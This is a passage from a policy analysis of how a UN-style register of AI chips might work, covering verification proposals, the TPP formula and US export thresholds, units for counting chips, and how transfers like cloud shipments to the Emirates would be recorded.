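Sampling makes inspections cheaper. If one in every hundred of a company's chips took part in a forbidden training run, an inspector who picks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can only pick chips that are in the directory, so a company that did its forbidden training entirely on unlisted chips would pass every inspection. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on a complete directory.

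One proposal would build the register by starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. A consortium would monitor their production lines to learn the total output, then track the silicon through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its number under that owner's name and update the entry if the chip was resold or damaged.

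This does not cover chips sold before the system starts. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to find them, but expected them to matter less as newer chips overtook them. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The problem has grown since 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that total sales now exceed 15 million H100-equivalents.

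Baker's version, a hypothetical treaty, adds a rule that AI chips may only be in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or briefly in transit between them. If inspectors found a large stock anywhere else, it would be a violation, whatever the chips were being used for.

Much of Baker's design is meant to prevent cheating. An operator might carry chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so some inspectors would watch the exits. It might claim that the chips they asked to see had just been shipped, so it would have to keep every chip for a minimum period after arrival. It might report that it had melted down chips that it had really sold, so inspectors would attend the destruction. Baker says the design is "not a policy suggestion". He wanted to show that methods with successful precedents in nuclear arms control could handle most of the verification.

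Baker proposes so many layers of verification because of the failures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Its original system concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres could likewise miss undeclared ones.

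### A public register and an American one

Under the forum proposal, the maker would register each new chip. The buyer, ideally together with the seller, would confirm every later sale within about a week. Cloud companies would also record who rents their chips.

The proposal's most original idea is a deposit of, for example, 5 per cent of a chip's price. The maker would pay it, and the organisation would refund it in instalments over five years to the registered owner at the time. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000 and the refund $400 a year. Unclaimed refunds would show which chips were no longer accounted for. A smuggler could probably accept losing $400 a year, so the deposit would work better against carelessness than against deliberate evasion. Its advantage is that only the few companies that make AI chips have to agree to it.

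Convergence Analysis also started with the chipmakers. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market, so BIS would need only two or three companies to cooperate to register new chips. That count left out companies such as Google, which at the time mostly kept their own chips.

Resales would be harder to track. The United States had never required two foreign companies to report a sale between them, and doing so would mean extending its export law and threatening to cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object. It also thought BIS lacked the money to enforce the policy without help from Congress.

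It predicted that the US government would soon want such a register. The monthly reports that BIS began to require in November 2026 are only a small step towards one. Even a complete American register would do little to reassure China, because Chinese officials could not see it and the US would use it against Chinese buyers.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to find every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared facility and send the technical body a list. States would update the list at least every 90 days, whereas they are asked to report to the UN Register only once a year.

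States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders, and wait for the technical body to approve. Advance notice was also the main obstacle in the permanent members' 1992 talks. The draft treaty would go further by giving the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either could presumably block the other's shipments.

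Finding the chips would take several methods. Owners would have to declare them, makers would hand over several years of sales records, and satellites would be used to look for the buildings, power lines and waste heat of large data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

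The treaty's rules begin at a size well below the smallest that outsiders could probably detect. Between those two sizes, other countries would depend mostly on each government's search of its own territory. International inspectors would oversee these searches, but each government would run its own, even if it wanted to hide chips.

Researchers who review the technical options are fairly optimistic about registers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is more cautious about building tracking devices into chips, since an owner could alter the hardware or fake its location. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. The UN Register's form has never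 been technically demanding, yet more than half of the UN's members still don't fill it in.

### Building confidence or verifying a limit

These proposals are mostly meant to enforce rules, while the UN Register is meant to inform governments that have not agreed to limit their weapons. This difference affects how complete a register has to be.

Suppose a government fears that its rival has two million AI chips. The rival reports one million, and the government believes the report leaves out at most a fifth of the rival's chips. The true total is then at most 1.25 million, so the government can plan for far fewer chips than it feared, even though the report is incomplete. It needs some basis for believing that no more than a fifth is missing, such as exporters' figures or its own intelligence.

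Suppose the two have agreed on a limit of one million chips each. The same report would show the rival exactly at the limit when it may be 250,000 chips over, an excess about fifteen times the number Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. That gap was tolerable when the two were only exchanging information, but it could make the agreement worthless.

A register that misses chips can also make a limit harder to keep. Baker argues that weak verification makes states more tempted to break the rules because they expect others to do so first. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips for the same reason, writing that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

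Even so, they would start with voluntary reports. An appendix to the draft treaty describes how governments might work up to it in stages:

- The United States and China, perhaps with a few other countries, begin tracking chips and make limited declarations of what they find.
- The two then exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centres. Other countries start to disclose figures such as their number of data centres, on a standard form.
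- Verified limits come only after that.

The first two stages resemble a UN Register for chips more closely than anything else in these proposals, although Scher and colleagues call the whole sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

Baker also favours starting with an incomplete system and closing its gaps when governments are ready. He notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The UN Register, by contrast, has not developed as its founders planned, and reporting holdings and national production is still optional. One reason for the difference may be that the shock of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led governments to strengthen inspections, while no failure of the Register has alarmed them as much.

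### Why the proposals overlook the UN Register

None of the five proposals takes the UN Register as its model. Shavit, Baker and the forum proposal all draw mainly on nuclear treaties, while Convergence Analysis draws on American arms export rules. Scher and colleagues cite the warship inventories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the declarations of chemical weapons plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and START I, the 1991 treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their nuclear missiles.

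The choice makes sense for anyone looking for ways to catch cheats, because the Register has no inspectors. It also makes secrecy look like a smaller obstacle than the Register's record suggests. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and that the superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were. But they did so under binding treaties and got something in return, such as access to nuclear technology or limits on the other side's missiles. A state that joined a voluntary exchange of chip data would get only other states' data in return.

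### What governments have said

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

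Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the most detailed description of the agenda. In a speech reported by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he listed a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and ways to keep human judgment in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same list. Neither report mentions an exchange of data on chips or data centres.

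Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

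The governments may have discussed hardware in private. Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. But the two governments' public dealings over chips are hostile. The American rule on rented computing, which China's foreign and commerce ministries had opposed, took effect on the day of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

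A bilateral exchange currently looks more likely than a UN one. The United States ordered its withdrawal from the UN Register in January, and at the Shenzhen summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, more of the world's chips will end up in the United States.

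## What to count: units and thresholds for AI chips

The Register can count battle tanks because they are roughly comparable, but AI chips differ far more. Nvidia's best chip of 2026 does about 60 times as much arithmetic per second as a chip it began selling to China in 2024. If a country reports 20,000 chips, readers need to know which models they are.

Governments and researchers measure chips by their number, total processing performance (TPP), H100-equivalents, memory bandwidth, electrical power or value. These measures can give very different results for the same shipment.

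### How to calculate total processing performance

An AI chip spends most of its time on one operation, the multiply-accumulate, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The US export rules build their measure on it. The current definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

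TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers by convention count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

Nvidia lists the H100 at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP because each number is half as long. Without the bit length in the formula, a company could double its chip's score by quoting its speed on 8-bit numbers.

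The table applies the formula to six Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | On sale from | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989.5 (16-bit) | 15,832 | 1 | 3.35 |
| H20, for China | 2024 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
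| H200 | 2024 | 989.5 (16-bit) | 15,832 | 1 | 4.8 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 140,000 | 8.8 | 22 |

The H100-equivalents are each chip's TPP divided by 15,832. They are easier to picture than TPP but less exact than they look, because they depend on which performance figure is used. The GB300 does 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which makes it worth 3.8 H100s, but only about 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which makes it worth 2.5. BIS uses the highest TPP. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin when it runs models. That figure relies on data compression and would give a TPP of 200,000. Anyone who publishes H100-equivalents has to state which figures they used.

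TPP also measures theoretical peak performance, which no chip sustains in practice. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H100's TPP, but engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly got only about 60 per cent of the H100's performance when running models on it. A register that used TPP would probably overstate the performance of China's domestic chips relative to Nvidia's.

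### How designers fit chips under the limits

BIS's main limit for AI chips is a TPP of 4,800, just below the A100's 4,992. A limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade, because a designer could replace one powerful chip with four smaller ones and let the buyer connect them. BIS therefore also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more.

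A lower set of thresholds applies to sales to fewer countries. It covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia made the H20 from the same processor as the H100, with most of its arithmetic units switched off. Its TPP is 2,368, 32 points under the 2,400 limit, and its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 limit. The chip therefore fell below every limit in the American list.

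Nvidia had done something similar before. BIS's 2022 limits applied only to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and H800 but left their arithmetic almost unchanged, so the H800 had the same TPP as the H100. A year later, BIS replaced those limits with simpler ones in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). Each time, Nvidia reduced what BIS measured and kept most of the rest. Chip designers would have the same incentive under a register if being counted affected their sales.

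### One shipment, six measures

The table converts a hypothetical import of 20,000 H20s into H100 equivalents under each measure. It assumes an H20 costs about $12,000 and an H100 about $30,000, roughly what the press reported in 2024.

| Measure | The shipment | Equal to this many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more | None | 0 |
| Total processing performance | 47.4 million | 3,000 |
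| Value | $240 million | 8,000 |
| Electrical power at full load | 8 megawatts | 11,400 |
| Number of chips | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 80,000 terabytes per second | 23,900 |

Under a per-chip reporting threshold of 4,800, the country would have nothing to report, even though it would have gained the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s in processing performance and almost 24,000 in memory bandwidth.

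Memory bandwidth matters because it can limit how fast a model writes text. The model produces a word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore produce a single answer up to a fifth faster, although it can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second.

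Training and reading a long document before answering both depend much more on arithmetic. Arithmetic also matters more when a data centre answers many users at once, because it can share each reading of the parameters among them. For running models, the shipment is therefore equivalent to somewhere between 3,000 and 24,000 H100s, depending on the work. For training, the lower figure is the better guide.

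BIS could not rely on its TPP limits when it restricted the H20 in April 2025, so it wrote to Nvidia requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, allows case-by-case review of a chip for China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 easily meets both limits, while AMD's MI325X only just meets the TPP limit, at about 20,900.

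Applicants also have to give BIS five figures for each type of chip:

- its TPP
- its total memory bandwidth
- its interconnect bandwidth, the speed of all its connections to other equipment
- the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor
- its power use when running at maximum TPP

The definitions prevent double counting: if a chip reaches some memory through its interconnect, the applicant counts that bandwidth only as interconnect. An independent laboratory checks every figure except the power, and it may test a sample from each batch. These five figures could serve as a model for a register's technical annex, because companies already know them and an independent laboratory can measure them.

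### Limits per chip, shipment, country and cluster

American officials and outside researchers have tried applying limits to several things. The largest set of limits comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau never enforced. Its quantity limits are all in total processing performance (TPP), which the table converts into equivalent numbers of H100s.

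| What the limit applies to | Limit | H100s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | TPP of 4,800 | 0.3 | Current US rules |
| One chip, for case-by-case review of sales to China | TPP of 21,000, plus the memory limit | 1.3 | US rule of January 2026 |
| A cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty |
| A shipment that the exporter must notify | 3.2 million TPP | 200 | Diffusion rule |
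| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | Diffusion rule |
| One buyer in an allied country, before the exporter must send BIS the buyer's certificate | 253 million TPP | 16,000 | Diffusion rule |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 | Diffusion rule |
| One approved company in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Diffusion rule |

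The draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 used then-current chips as its unit. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the lowest tier covered orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s or their equivalent. A thousand GB300s equal either 2,500 or 3,800 H100s, depending on the bit length used for the comparison, so a buyer of older chips could not tell from the threshold alone which tier applied.

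A per-chip threshold is the simplest to apply, because anyone can look up the model. It ignores quantity, so one H100 in a university laboratory counts and 20,000 H20s do not.

**Per shipment.** Exporters can avoid a per-shipment threshold by splitting orders. Under the diffusion rule, an exporter selling 1,000 H100s to a buyer could have sent five shipments of 200, each with a TPP of 3.17 million, just under the 3.2 million that triggered a notice. BIS anticipated this by requiring a certificate from the buyer for shipments under this exemption, which the exporter had to pass on within 30 days. A register with a shipment threshold would need a similar way of adding up small orders.

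BIS added up a buyer's shipments from all exporters over a year, so splitting an order into smaller shipments did not avoid the threshold. But buyers certified their own totals, and a buyer could set up several companies and certify each one separately.

A national total is closest to what the Register collects, and it is the figure a neighbouring country would most want. But it doesn't show whether 50,000 H100s are in one data centre, where a company could train an advanced model with them, or spread across 500 offices.

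A per-cluster threshold matches the danger best, because training an advanced model takes many connected chips. But the reporting government has to know how the chips are connected, and an owner can change that in a few days without buying anything.

The cluster limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty makes most sense alongside its limits on training. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s running continuously at their 16-bit peak would need about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. A cluster just under the reporting limit could therefore do training that requires approval, but it could hardly reach the banned level.

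A register meant to build confidence does not have to be as complete as one used to check compliance with a treaty limit, so its reporting threshold can be much higher. If 1,000 owners each had 500 H100-equivalents that they did not have to report, the register would miss 500,000, or about three per cent of the 15 million that Epoch AI counts as sold worldwide.

### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

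Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 in 2020, and its Rubin chip has a TPP of 140,000 in 2026. That is a 28-fold increase in about six years, or a doubling roughly every 15 months. A threshold of 4,800 was 96 per cent of the best Nvidia chip's TPP in 2020, 30 per cent in 2022 and about 3 per cent in 2026.

A fixed limit on each chip therefore covers more and more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, more than the A100. BIS has to set separate rules for chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. These chips are not controlled below a TPP of 4,800, and above that limit they can qualify for special exemptions. The GAIN AI Act, an American bill, would use the same limit to decide which chips a company must offer to American buyers before foreign ones.

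A fixed limit on quantity becomes tighter as the leading companies' computing power grows. The diffusion rule's 790 million TPP per country would have covered about 158,000 A100s, 50,000 H100s, 13,000 GB300s or 5,600 Rubin chips, all with the same total computing power. In early 2025 the country limit was larger than the allocation for a single approved company. By 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that allocation, because BIS raised the company figure every quarter and left the country figure unchanged.

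Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed ban on training above 10^24 operations would allow more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly for that reason, and they would let governments change it later. The limit is already below what developers used to train some models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

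The United States had this problem with ordinary computers, which it measured from the early 1990s in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit for sales to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose from 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 by 2002. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer with pictures of tanks because the computer was fast enough to exceed an export limit.

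By 2006, four government departments had concluded that MTOPS could not distinguish cheap off-the-shelf machines from the specialised supercomputers that worried them, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited the simulation of nuclear weapons, but AI developers later turned to shorter numbers, which BIS began counting again with TPP. As of August 2026, applicants for a licence to export computers still had to give the 2006 measure, while those exporting AI chips had to add up the TPP of every chip, according to a copy of the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*.

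There are three ways to deal with the problem.

**A moving limit** rises automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the TPP of the best chip on sale. That would have been about 500 in 2020, 1,600 in 2022 and 14,000 in 2026. The A100 and the H20 would already have dropped out, and the H100 would follow with the next generation. Hundreds of thousands of working H100s would then disappear from the register despite being as capable as before. Governments could avoid this by applying each new limit only to new models.

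A moving limit can also follow a schedule. In the diffusion rule, BIS gave approved companies quarterly limits for two years and a single limit for 2027, eight times the first. BIS set these limits to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the leading developers to need. Companies could have planned around them, but the forecast behind a schedule can be wrong, and the schedule needs careful drafting. Another BIS schedule, for chips leaving a factory, has one limit for 2027 and another for 2029 onwards, but its wording gives none for 2028.

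**A periodic review** lets experts respond to changes that have already happened. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the limit for high-performance computers in 2016, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on a change at its 2015 meeting. The president also had to report to Congress, which he did in June 2016. For chips, the interval between reviews matters most. The Register's experts review its categories about every three years, and at the recent pace the best chip's TPP would rise about fivefold in that time. An annual review would keep the error to less than a factor of two. BIS planned to review the diffusion rule's allocations every year. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, defended its January 2026 change by arguing that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and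 Security, 2026).

A register with **no performance limit** would need another way to exclude phones, cars and games consoles. Each weak chip adds little to a total measured in TPP, but there are a great many of them. If a company sold 200 million phones in a year, each able to do 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, they would add up to 56 billion TPP, or 3.5 million H100-equivalents, though nobody could train an advanced model on them. The register could exclude such devices by, for example, counting only chips made for data centres, but that definition depends on what the maker claims, and buyers do put graphics cards into servers.

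A workable compromise is a low fixed limit for data centre chips, combined with an annual list of the models that count. A technical panel could add the H20 to the list by name as soon as it went on sale, without first agreeing on a formula that covered it. The panel would need the power to act without consensus, or one government could keep its own company's chip off the list.

### Memory, unpackaged chips and whole servers

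An AI chip takes several forms on its way to a data centre, and a register that counted each one would count the same computing power several times. Suppose a Taiwanese packaging company exports 1,000 finished chips to an assembler in Malaysia, which builds them into servers and exports those to Brazil. Adding up the exports gives 2,000 chips. If each country subtracts its exports from its imports, the result is zero for Malaysia and 1,000 for Brazil, which is correct. The diffusion rule dealt with the same problem by excluding shipments for manufacturing from the country limits. Factories had to keep records of the controlled chips that entered and left, and update them at least every six months.

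The simplest rule is to count a chip after it has been packaged with its memory, and to convert anything larger into chips. A server with eight H100s would then count as eight chips with a combined TPP of 126,656. A rack of 72 GB300s has a TPP of about 4.3 million, enough on its own to require a notice under the diffusion rule.

Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Since 2024 Nvidia's leading products have contained two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in a single package. In 2025 Nvidia announced a Rubin rack with 144 processors, counting each die, but in 2026 it sold the same rack as having 72, counting each package. A country that reported dies one year and packages the next would appear to have lost half its stock. TPP avoids this problem because BIS adds up all the processing units in the package.

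Unpackaged dies need their own rule, because a buyer could import dies and memory separately and have a local company assemble them. In 2024, investigators took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die from TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The Register counts a complete weapon in kit form, and a chip register could likewise count a die when it leaves for a country that does not report on its packaging plants.

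A factory often can't tell what a die will be used for, so it can't always calculate the TPP. BIS gave factories a substitute test based on the number of transistors, the tiny switches in a chip. The factory multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit on each square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimetres has at most 25 billion transistors, and one of 400 has at most 40 billion. BIS presumes that an advanced die is an AI chip for data centres unless an approved designer certifies otherwise or the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. If a package contains several dies, BIS counts their transistors together.

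High-bandwidth memory is on the American control list, and exports to China and other embargoed countries require a licence. A register should list it separately and not convert it into H100-equivalents, since the same memory will later be counted inside finished chips. The memory figures would be most useful as a check on reported chip numbers. An H100 uses five stacks of this memory, an H200 six and a GB300 eight. If the three main memory makers reported selling ten million stacks in a year and chipmakers reported a million chips, those chips would account for at most eight million stacks, leaving two million to explain. Those stacks might be in a warehouse or in undeclared chips.

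Stocks also shrink. Under the diffusion rule, a chip that its owner lost, damaged, moved elsewhere or resold no longer counted towards the limit. A register that only added up transfers would keep counting these chips, and after five years it could considerably overstate a country's working stock. But a government that wanted to hide chips could report them as broken, so the register would need to list losses separately and let other governments question them.

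### Which unit suits which purpose

No single unit does everything a register needs. The best choice depends on the question that a government wants to answer.

| Purpose | Best unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an exporter's figure with an importer's | Number of chips, by model | Says nothing about performance without a list of specifications |
| Comparing countries' capacity to train models | TPP, or H100-equivalents for general readers | Theoretical peak; ignores links between chips |
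| Comparing capacity to run models | Memory bandwidth, together with TPP | Depends on the type of work |
| Checking for undeclared data centres | Electrical power | Cannot separate AI chips from other equipment |
| Checking against customs and company accounts | Value | Changes with prices |
| Deciding which chips count | TPP, density and memory bandwidth, with a list of models | Designers build chips to fit under it |

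Power is a poor measure of capacity because chips are becoming more efficient. The H100 has a TPP of about 23 per watt and the GB300 about 43, so a data centre that replaced one with the other could nearly double its computing power on the same electricity. The advantage of measuring power is that outsiders can sometimes estimate it from satellite images or the size of a grid connection, without the owner's help. A government that declared 10,000 H100s at a site would struggle to explain a 100-megawatt supply, since the chips need only 7 megawatts and their servers and cooling perhaps as much again.

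A register that collects the model and number of chips does not have to choose one unit for its form, because anyone can calculate the TPP, memory bandwidth and approximate power from those two facts and a published list of specifications. The model and number cannot be worked out from a TPP total. If a government had reported its 20,000 H20s in 2024 only as 47.4 million TPP, nobody could later tell whether it owned 20,000 H20s or 3,000 H100s, although the H20s are much better suited to running models. A register that kept the model names could also adopt a new unit later and recalculate its figures for earlier years, which the American government could not easily do when it gave up MTOPS.

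The Register's designers faced the same choice in 1992, when they asked for a category and a number and left the type of weapon to the remarks. The case for naming the model is stronger for chips, because performance varies much more within one category. The difficulty is with chips that companies design for their own use and don't sell. Google publishes specifications for most of its chips, but other companies may not. Where specifications aren't published, a government could report the five figures that BIS already requires from exporters to China. Those would be enough to calculate every measure in the table except value.

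## Who would report, what a transfer is and what would be public

Governments that agree on how to count AI chips must still decide which movements to report, who should report them and who may read the reports. The Register has rules on all three, and a single example shipment is enough to show which of them would work for chips.

### One shipment on the Register's form

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had American licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips to the United Arab Emirates as newer GB300s. Measured by TPP, that is about 5,000 GB300s, or about 70 racks of 72. Microsoft did not say where the racks would come from. Suppose an American cloud company makes a shipment of this size by a common route. Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, an assembler builds them into racks in Mexico, and the cloud company installs the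 racks in its own data centre in Abu Dhabi.

Under the Register, a transfer occurs only when title and control pass to another state. That rule was meant for governments, so applying it to AI chips means treating a company's chips as belonging to its home country. The table follows the chips through one plausible set of contracts.

| Step | Where the chips are | Who gains title | Transfer under the Register's rules |
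|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC sells the chips to Nvidia | Taiwan | An American company | Taiwan to United States, 5,040 |
| Nvidia sells them to the assembler | Taiwan, then Mexico | A Mexican company | United States to Mexico, 5,040 |
| The assembler sells the racks to the cloud company | Mexico | An American company | Mexico to United States, 5,040 |
| The cloud company ships the racks to its data centre | Mexico, then the Emirates | Nobody | None |
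| The cloud company rents out computing time | The Emirates | Nobody | None |

The 5,040 chips count as three transfers totalling 15,120 chips, none of them to the Emirates. TSMC's sale to Nvidia counts even though the chips have not moved, because a state can receive weapons on the supplier's territory, according to a 2001 United Nations information booklet. The Emirates' neighbours would most want to know about the voyage to Abu Dhabi, but it does not count, for the same reason that a government need not report tanks it sends to its own battalion abroad.

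Taiwan can't file a return, and the United States has ordered its officials to stop taking part, so only Mexico is left to report. Its published return would show that 5,040 chips had arrived from the United States and gone back there.

The form works better than the definition. If a chip register recorded where the chips end up instead of who holds title, one line could replace the three:

| Column | Entry if title decides | Entry if location decides |
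|---|---|---|
| B. Final importer | United States | United Arab Emirates |
| C. Number of items | 5,040, in each of three entries | 5,040 |
| D. State of origin | Unclear | Taiwan |
| E. Intermediate location | None | Mexico |
| Remarks | GB300 | GB300, property of an American cloud company |

Column E, which records intermediate locations, suits Mexico well. The booklet gives the example of missiles that one country sends to a second, which fits them to aircraft for a third. The missile exporter reports the third country as the final importer and the second as the intermediate location.

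Column D is harder, because a GB300 has an American design, a processor from Taiwan and memory that probably comes from South Korea. Under the booklet's instructions, the last exporter of a weapon that several countries make together reports it and mentions the others under column D or remarks, and states leave out components. If the rack is the complete item and the chip only a component, the record would show 70 racks exported by Mexico and omit Taiwan, which is another reason to count packaged chips.

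Governments already use the remarks column to explain the numbers they report. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* for 2024 lists a Cromwell tank, a Second World War model, for public display in Australia, and five Challenger 2s for Ukraine's armed forces. For chips, the owner matters as much as the purpose does for tanks, so the owner should have a separate column.

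### Owner, location and user

Title and control are a sensible test for whether tanks have been transferred, because a battalion abroad still obeys its own government. For chips, the main argument for recording location is that the host country could seize them in a crisis, as the Emirati police could at a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The argument for recording ownership is that the owner decides every day who uses the chips and can cut off a customer from another continent.

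Current projects in the Emirates show why the choice matters. Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there by November 2025, but the Register's rules would not count any of them as a transfer to the Emirates. Stargate UAE is a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of its chips and OpenAI as the user, and projects the equivalent of about two million H100s there by early 2028. The Register's rules would count these chips as an Emirati import, although an American company will use them.

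Under the original plan between the American and Emirati governments, the Emirates would receive 500,000 advanced chips a year. According to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence export thousands AI chips UAE*, 400,000 of those would go to projects managed by American firms. If those firms also owned the chips, a register that counted only chips whose title passed to Emirati owners would include only a fifth of the chips that arrived.

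A register based on ownership would also have to decide which country each company belongs to. In July 2026 the United States let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply through a special process unless they have become American companies. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define how a company becomes American. It could mean moving the headquarters, finding an American parent or changing the shareholders. If G42 became American, the register would reassign all its chips from the Emirates to the United States, even if none had physically moved.

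Renting is harder to record than ownership because the chips stay where they are and their owner doesn't change. If a foreign developer rented a quarter of the Abu Dhabi shipment for a year, it could use 1,260 GB300s as if it had imported them, but no government would have a transfer to report.

Cloud companies could report rentals in chip-hours, by the customer's country. The developer in this example would use about 11 million GB300-hours. Providers generally charge by time or by use, so they should have most of the figures. But a customer could obscure its country by renting through a subsidiary or a reseller, and a report by site would quickly go out of date. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, explains that work can move between data centres almost without interruption, and that the big cloud companies disclose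 neither their clients nor where they process the clients' data. An annual total for each provider and customer country would avoid the problem of work moving between sites and reveal less about individual clients.

### Taiwan's place in a chip register

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and China did not take part in the Register for nine years because of American entries about Taiwan. A UN chip register would therefore face the same dispute from the start.

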